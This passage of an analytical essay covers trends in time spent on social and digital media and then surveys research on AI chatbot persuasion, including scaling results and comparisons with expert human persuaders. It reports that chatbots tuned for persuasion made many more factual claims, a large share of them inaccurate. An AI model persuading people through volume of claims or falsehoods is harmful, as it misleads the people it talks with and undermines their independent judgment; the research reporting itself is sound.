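| Work and education | 3.76 |
| Housework, shopping and care for others | 3.32 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.21 |
| Calls, volunteering, religion and other activities | 0.74 |
| Leisure and sport | 5.16 |

Television took 2.61 hours of the leisure time. Games and leisure computer use, a category that includes social media and board games, took 37 minutes. Together they filled 63% of leisure time, so they could grow by only about 60%, less than one doubling, before taking up all of it. The limit is tighter for people aged 35 to 44, who have 3.9 hours of leisure, than for those over 75, who have 7.4.

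People get around this limit by doing two things at once. The survey records only a person's main activity, so an hour of scrolling in front of the television counts as an hour of television. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes an Ampere Analysis study that counts both activities and puts the average British or American adult's time with media at 11 hours a day, more than twice the leisure time in the American survey.

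Counting overlapping hours twice can also hide a plateau. S&P Global (2026) reports that people in the UK spent 8.8 hours a day on video, audio and gaming in 2025, up from 6.7 hours in 2021. Video fell from 4.8 hours in 2024 to 4.6 in 2025. If people play more music while gaming, the total rises even though they spend no more of the day with media. Before comparing a media total with the length of a day, a forecaster has to know whether it counts overlapping hours twice.

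### Did social media time peak in 2022?

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* published an analysis of surveys by the audience research company GWI, covering 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked* (2025), a licensed copy of the article, reports that time spent on social media peaked in 2022. At the end of 2024, people aged 16 and over across the developed world spent an average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day on social platforms, almost 10% less than in 2022. The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users.

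The article argues that this was more than the end of a pandemic bump, because use had followed a smooth curve up and then down over more than a decade. The exception was North America, where use was still climbing and by 2024 was 15% higher than in Europe. *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*, a blog post by the media agency the7stars, adds that time spent fell faster in Asia-Pacific than in Europe.

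Other surveys give different results. S&P Global (2025) reports that American adults spent 2.4 hours a day on social media in the third quarter of 2025, down from 2.7 in 2023. Both surveys could be right if American use peaked in 2024 or later, but they may also define social media differently. For the typical user worldwide, Meltwater and We Are Social's *New report finds that the world averaged 8.4 new social media users* (2024) gives 2 hours 23 minutes a day, while Meltwater's *2027 Global Digital Report* gives 19 hours 18 minutes a week, or about 2 hours 45 minutes a day. This looks like a 15% rise, but Kemp, who writes the series, advises against calculating trends across editions because sources and definitions change.

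Measured data show no plateau in total time online, at least in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, tracks what a panel of people visit on their phones, tablets and computers. Its *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025) puts adults' time online at 4 hours 30 minutes a day in May 2025, 10 minutes more than a year before. Time on YouTube rose from 47 to 51 minutes, excluding YouTube viewing on television sets, which Ofcom says has doubled since 2022. The share of online adults who visited X fell from 45% to 39%.

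These figures don't directly contradict the *Financial Times*, because time online also includes maps, banking and shopping. Time on social media could fall while the total rises. But YouTube, which Ofcom counts as the largest social platform, was still growing.

Meta's statements also suggest growth. In October 2025 it told investors that better recommendations had led to 5% more time on Facebook in the third quarter, and that video time on Instagram had risen more than 30% in a year. However, Meta chooses which figures to announce, and some of the extra video time may have replaced time spent looking at photos.

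For now, the evidence supports a plateau or decline in the time people in many rich countries say they spend on social media, but not a plateau in time spent on digital media as a whole.

### Self-reports and device logs

People are poor at estimating their own digital media use. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of only about 0.38 between self-reported and logged use.

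Estimates of Americans' screen time depend heavily on the method. Adults told S&P Global that they spent 2.4 hours (144 minutes) a day on social media, but the time-use survey recorded only 37 minutes for all games and leisure computer use. Much of the difference probably comes from scrolling during other activities, which the time-use survey doesn't count. Measured British data also suggest this kind of overlap. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* puts time online for those aged 15 to 17 at two days a week, or almost seven hours a day, which is more than the 5.7 hours of daily leisure that Americans aged 15 to 19 have.

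Device logs can also give different figures. We Are Social's *New report* (2025) gives 46 minutes a day on Instagram for the UK, while Ofcom gives 20. The higher figure covers the Android app. Ofcom's covers adults who visit Instagram on phones, tablets and computers, and many of them may visit only briefly.

Errors in self-reported time distort a trend only if they change over time. If people always reported 20% too much, a 10% fall in reported time would still mean a 10% fall in use. But GWI's respondents increasingly open the apps by reflex to fill spare moments, and people may forget many short visits more easily than one long session, so reported time could fall while real time stayed flat. Comparing surveys and logs from the same people over several years would show whether this has happened.

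### Are products becoming more addictive?

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, argued in his 2010 essay *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* that technology keeps producing more concentrated versions of things people like. The same process that improves useful products also makes drugs, food and entertainment harder to resist. He predicted that the world would become more addictive over the 40 years after the essay than it had in the previous 40, and that customs for resisting new products would develop too slowly to keep up.

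A plateau in minutes doesn't refute this. Suppose people divide their leisure according to the pull of each option. If A is the pull of digital products and B the pull of everything else, the digital share of leisure is

A/(A + B)

If A grows exponentially while B stays the same, this share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Products could therefore become more compelling at a constant percentage rate while time spent on them levelled off. An app that improves alone can take time from its rivals, but if all apps improve equally, they can gain time only from other activities.

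The time-use survey allows a rough estimate of A/B, here the ratio of time spent on games and leisure computer use to all other leisure time. Americans spent 25 minutes a day on these activities in 2015 and 37 minutes in 2025, while total leisure stayed at about 5.2 hours. The ratio rose from 0.087 to 0.136, or about 4.5% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would double every 16 years, and these activities would fill half of leisure time around 2070. Time spent socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day over the same decade.

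This is evidence that the pull of digital media is growing, but two dates can't show whether that growth is accelerating. The estimate also has errors in both directions. It leaves out scrolling in front of the television, and it counts any extra time spent on digital media because phones became cheaper or friends became busier as an effect of better products.

Difficulty stopping is closer to what Graham meant than time spent, since people can spend more time on something because they enjoy it. In Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026), 67% of British adults online say they sometimes spend too long on their devices, and 40% say this happens most days. These answers show that the problem is common, but one year's data can't show whether it is growing. Some participants in Ofcom's interviews had set time limits, deleted apps or left their phones at home. The economist Tyler Cowen expects such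 adaptation to succeed. In Marginal Revolution's *New data on social media* (2025), he describes social media as a problem that would largely solve itself in time. The reported decline among young people fits his view better than Graham's.

Experiments that pay people to quit provide better evidence. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The median participant wanted about $100 to do so. Quitting freed an average of an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and watching television, and less on other social media. Afterwards, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group, which means many of them could cut back once their habit had been interrupted.

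In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to reduce their social media use for a limited time and separately let them set limits on their phones. Both reduced use, and the effect of the payments persisted after they ended, which supports the claim that social media is habit-forming. They also attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems, but that figure depends on their model.

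The amount people want to be paid to quit a platform is, on its own, a poor measure of how addictive it is. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Part of the $59 was therefore compensation for being left out. To test Graham's prediction, researchers would have to repeat the same offer with comparable people every few years and see whether the price rises and whether people return to their old use faster.

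### When one format replaces another

A plateau in social media use may be one S-curve in a series, like the successive lighting technologies described earlier. Platforms have already changed what they offer, so survey questions about "social media" now cover an activity closer to watching television. Meta told an American court in 2025 that users spent 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts, down from 22% two years before, and that the share on Instagram had fallen from 11% to 7%. According to Advanced Television, 49% of British adults who use social media actively post, share or comment, compared with 61% in 2024.

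One format can level off while others grow. Ofcom reports that the share of British homes with subscription streaming has largely levelled off at about 70%, while viewing of broadcasters' on-demand services grew 9% in a year.

AI chatbots are the newest competitor. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* reports that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 and 64% of adults had used one in the previous six months, and that 35% of the children who use them do so daily. If a teenager replaces 15 minutes of scrolling with chatting to an AI character, social media time falls but total digital time doesn't. Chatbots can't explain the 2022 peak, because ChatGPT came out in November of that year. They may have contributed to the later decline, but Ofcom's survey counts users rather than minutes, so it can't show how much.

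### Limits set by law

Governments can lower either factor by excluding some users or limiting the time users spend. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large social platforms to keep out children under 16. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government, or roughly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15. The count doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts, moved to other services or watched videos without logging in.

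People can avoid such a rule by using a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country. Ofcom reports that the number of British visitors to pornography sites fell after age checks became compulsory on 25 July 2025. Daily VPN use rose from about 650,000 people to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November. Some of the apparent fall in visitors may therefore have occurred because the statistics no longer count some British users as British.

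In 2019, China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible fall in heavy gaming. The data didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. The study doesn't test the tighter limit of three hours a week that China introduced in 2021.

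Even an effective minimum age may reduce total time only modestly. Suppose children under 16 are 8% of a platform's users and spend as much time on it as everyone else. If a law keeps half of them out, total time falls by 4%. A platform growing 5% a year would make up that loss in about ten months. The effect would be larger if people who start at 16 form weaker habits and use the platform less as adults, but it will take years to see whether this happens in the first age groups excluded in Australia.

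## Whether digital persuasion keeps getting stronger

Time spent on digital media can level off while their influence keeps growing, because influence also depends on how much each minute changes people's views. A medium's total influence is roughly the product of how many people it reaches, how many persuasive exposures each person has, how much each exposure changes their views, and how long the change lasts.

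Suppose a campaign in a country of 40 million adults uses AI chatbots to argue for a policy. Each conversation raises a person's support by ten points on a 100-point scale, and the change lasts a month on average.

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 million | 4 million |
| Conversations per person per year | 2 | 3 |
| Effect per conversation | 10 points | 10 points |
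| Average duration | 1 month | 1 month |
| Average shift across all adults at any moment | 0.04 points | 0.25 points |

The effect per conversation has stopped growing, but total influence is six times as large. Even in the fifth year, the campaign moves national opinion by only a quarter of a point, because most people never talk to the chatbot and those who do soon drift back toward their earlier views.

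The multiplication assumes that every exposure adds as much as the one before, which is often wrong. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. The initial effect was no larger with three messages than with one, but 83% of it remained after a week, compared with 32% after one message.

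### What advertisements and canvassers achieved

Older media provide a baseline. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people (*The small effects of political advertising are small*, 2020). In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about two points.

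Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small average effects hid large effects on particular groups. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and independents responded much like committed Democrats and Republicans. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight numbers without changing any conclusion, and reports that the largest favourable effect in any week was 0.43 points. If journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen a few striking successes and failures and probably tried to explain them.

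People in these experiments answered questions right after watching, but campaigns need effects that last until people vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

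The exceptions listed in PoliSciData's summary of the study include campaigns that worked hard to identify persuadable voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions, and contact made long before election day, though its effects tended to fade. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the group Working America used early experiments to choose whom to approach. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

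Online advertising has not obviously made political persuasion stronger. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

### Larger models and single messages

Researchers usually test AI persuasion on policies, where opinions are easier to move than in a presidential race. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 24 language models wrote 720 messages on ten US policy issues. Each of 25,982 American adults, assigned at random, read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing. The persuasion effect is the difference in average agreement between people who read a message and people who read nothing.

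The results fit a logarithmic relation:

effect in percentage points = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N/37.9)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9, whatever the starting size. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters gains as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, though the larger step costs far more. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human writers.

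A logarithm has diminishing returns but no ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tried curves that level off, and one of these, the log-logistic, fitted best. Its forecasts for larger models are much lower:

| Size of model | Gain over 300 billion parameters, logarithmic | Gain, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 2.9 points | Less than 1 point |
| 30 trillion | 5.8 points | 1.25 points |

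The two curves predicted results for models left out of the fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.47 and 1.40. As with time horizons, data from the rising part of the trend are not enough to tell which curve it will follow.

Their explanation for the diminishing returns gives some independent support for a ceiling. They scored messages for length, readability, moral and emotional language, and task completion, meaning whether the message was coherent and argued for the assigned position. Only task completion predicted persuasion, and adjusting for it removed most of the larger models' advantage. The best models already had the highest possible score for task completion. But this analysis was exploratory and covered only the features they measured. A model could still improve in other ways, such as choosing better evidence.

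The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, described an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 percentage points for single messages, but noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it. The published paper makes a more cautious claim, limited to a single exposure.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A conversation lets the model answer objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o changed them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message changed opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6.

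They varied several features separately. Post-training, in the table, is the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

| Change | Gain in persuasion effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
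| Choosing the most persuasive reply, companies' own models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The researchers trained a second model to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Training a model to imitate successful conversations, by contrast, did not make it significantly more persuasive. Telling the chatbot to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use the techniques of in-depth canvassing, worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

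If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase works out to roughly 1.1 points a year. Persuasiveness would then grow linearly while compute grows exponentially. However, among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a range from -1.2 to 1.9.

In other studies too, personalisation has brought limited gains, which seem to level off almost immediately. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers. MIT News reports that choosing advertisements by one characteristic, such as party, could make them 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but that adding more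 characteristics brought no further benefit.

The advantage of conversation is less certain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Differences between the countries and issues may explain the conflict with the British results.

Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. In the preprint of the *Science* paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate overall. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more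 claims rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. A large Llama model told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Combining the most effective features gave an estimated persuasion effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. In these conversations the models made 22 factual claims instead of about six, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

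### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

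| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI, studied which of their own conversations had worked and saw what the AI would have written in their place. This raised their effect by an estimated one point, which was not statistically significant.

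Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, the gap in persuasion between it and the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the persuasion effect correlated closely with the number of factual claims, and less closely with the number of accurate ones.

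The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four or five. They were as persuasive as a slowed-down AI that made more than twice as many, so some of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded in other ways.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. These sums are small, and a large or regular donation might be much harder to obtain.

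Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

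The follow-up and the 2025 experiments together suggest that AI's effect on attitudes fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months, but in the follow-up about 14% remained after a median of ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough.

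The design favoured the AI in some ways. Canvassers and debaters usually speak, but here they had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. Friends, doctors or experienced salespeople might do better. Everyone in the audience was a paid survey participant who had agreed to take part.

### Why beating experts leaves the ceiling open

When AI overtakes the best human persuaders, we learn that the ceiling on AI persuasion is at least as high as its present level, but it could be just above that level or far above it. Human performance would help to locate the ceiling only if human persuaders had already reached the limit of how far anyone can be persuaded, and the AI's lead shows that they had not.

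The speed experiment gives a better clue, because reading takes time. Going from 12 to 37 claims, or 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, which is about 2.6 points per doubling. The AI's side of a conversation ran to about 1,900 words, which takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Two more doublings would add about five points if the pattern held, but at the same number of words per claim, the text would take more than half an hour to read. A model could avoid part of this limit by making its claims more briefly or picking better ones, but readers would soon lose patience if it only wrote more.

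### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Attitude scales are bounded, but the measured effects are still well below the limit, even among opponents, for whom the preprint of the *Science* paper estimates a maximum of 26.5 points. The room for further persuasion shrinks as people come to agree. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who started with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement.

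Another argument is that few people are truly undecided, but the evidence is mixed. Independents were no more responsive to the 2016 advertisements than party supporters, and 48% of those who initially opposed a British policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with people. Firm loyalties still seem to matter. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on election choices. According to PsyPost, support for a ballot measure rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics, a stronger result than for the more polarised presidential race.

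Competing messages could limit influence even if persuasive ability keeps growing. In these experiments, the chatbot argued for only one side in each conversation. If two rival campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, the result may not change even if each side's effect grows from 10 to 20 points. The average effect of zero in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments is consistent with this, since voters in general elections hear from both sides, but party loyalty could explain it equally well. Rival messages cancel less if one side has better technology, or if the companies that supply the models decide which positions the models will argue for.

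So far there is only weak evidence that people may learn to distrust persuasive machines. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Their participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods: the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied. However, a single experiment with labels can't show how years of experience with manipulative chatbots would affect people.

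### Reasons to doubt that it is near

New methods have raised the apparent limit. The 12-point ceiling in the 2024 preprint applied to single messages from models not trained to persuade. A year later, the estimate for conversations using the best combination of methods was 15.9 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by more than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. But choosing the most persuasive reply helped proprietary models much less than open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that proprietary models produce more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

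Longer or repeated conversations might also increase the effect. Nobody knows how well this works over months, and results with other methods are not encouraging. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines 77 attempts to reduce hostility between American party supporters. The attempts shifted feelings by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the change faded within two weeks. Conversations in the 2026 experiments already lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people may want to argue about policy for that long without pay.

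The strongest case for continued growth is how widely chatbots are used. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange texts with voters. They also cite work finding that online content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Influence could therefore grow for years after the effect per conversation levels off. However, most everyday conversations with chatbots are not meant to persuade, so counting users would greatly overstate exposure to persuasion.

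### Field evidence and a series that could show a trend

Research other than survey experiments points to effects that a test of single messages would miss. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, describes a 2026 study of the algorithm behind X's "For You" feed. The algorithm made users' attitudes more conservative, mainly by leading them to follow conservative activists. Users kept seeing those accounts after the researchers switched the algorithm off, so the change lasted. The notes contrast this with studies of Meta's platforms that found no effect.

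Changing people's attitudes is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which the two effects were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Growing effects on attitudes in experiments would therefore not establish that effects on votes or donations are growing too.

To fit a trend in the effect per conversation, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment every year with the same issues, questions, control group, conversation length and recruitment method. Each year they would need to test the newest models alongside at least one old model. If the old model's effect fell over the years, people would have become harder to persuade, so this comparison would also test the argument about learned distrust. Follow-ups after fixed intervals would show how long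 the effect lasts, and researchers would need usage records to determine how many people were reached and how often.

Part of such a series exists for advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analyses a complete archive of 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on one platform in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Selective publication can't distort a complete archive, but two election years are too few to show a curve.

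The AI studies are harder to compare. The best combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points in the 2025 paper, while AI achieved 13 to 14 points in the experiments that followed. This drop may not mean that AI became less persuasive, because the later experiments used ten issues instead of 707, had a different control group, and did not select the best combination in the same way.

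The 2026 paper comes closest to a comparable series because its three attitude experiments used the same ten policies, questions and control conversation. AI's effect was about 13 to 14 points in the two experiments from around November 2025 and about 13 points in the one from around April 2026, when newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 were available. The effect could still have been growing at the 1.1 points a year estimated from growing compute, since that would have added only half a point in five months. The margin of error on these comparisons is about 1.5 points, so growth at that rate would take well over a year to detect, and a slowdown would take even longer.
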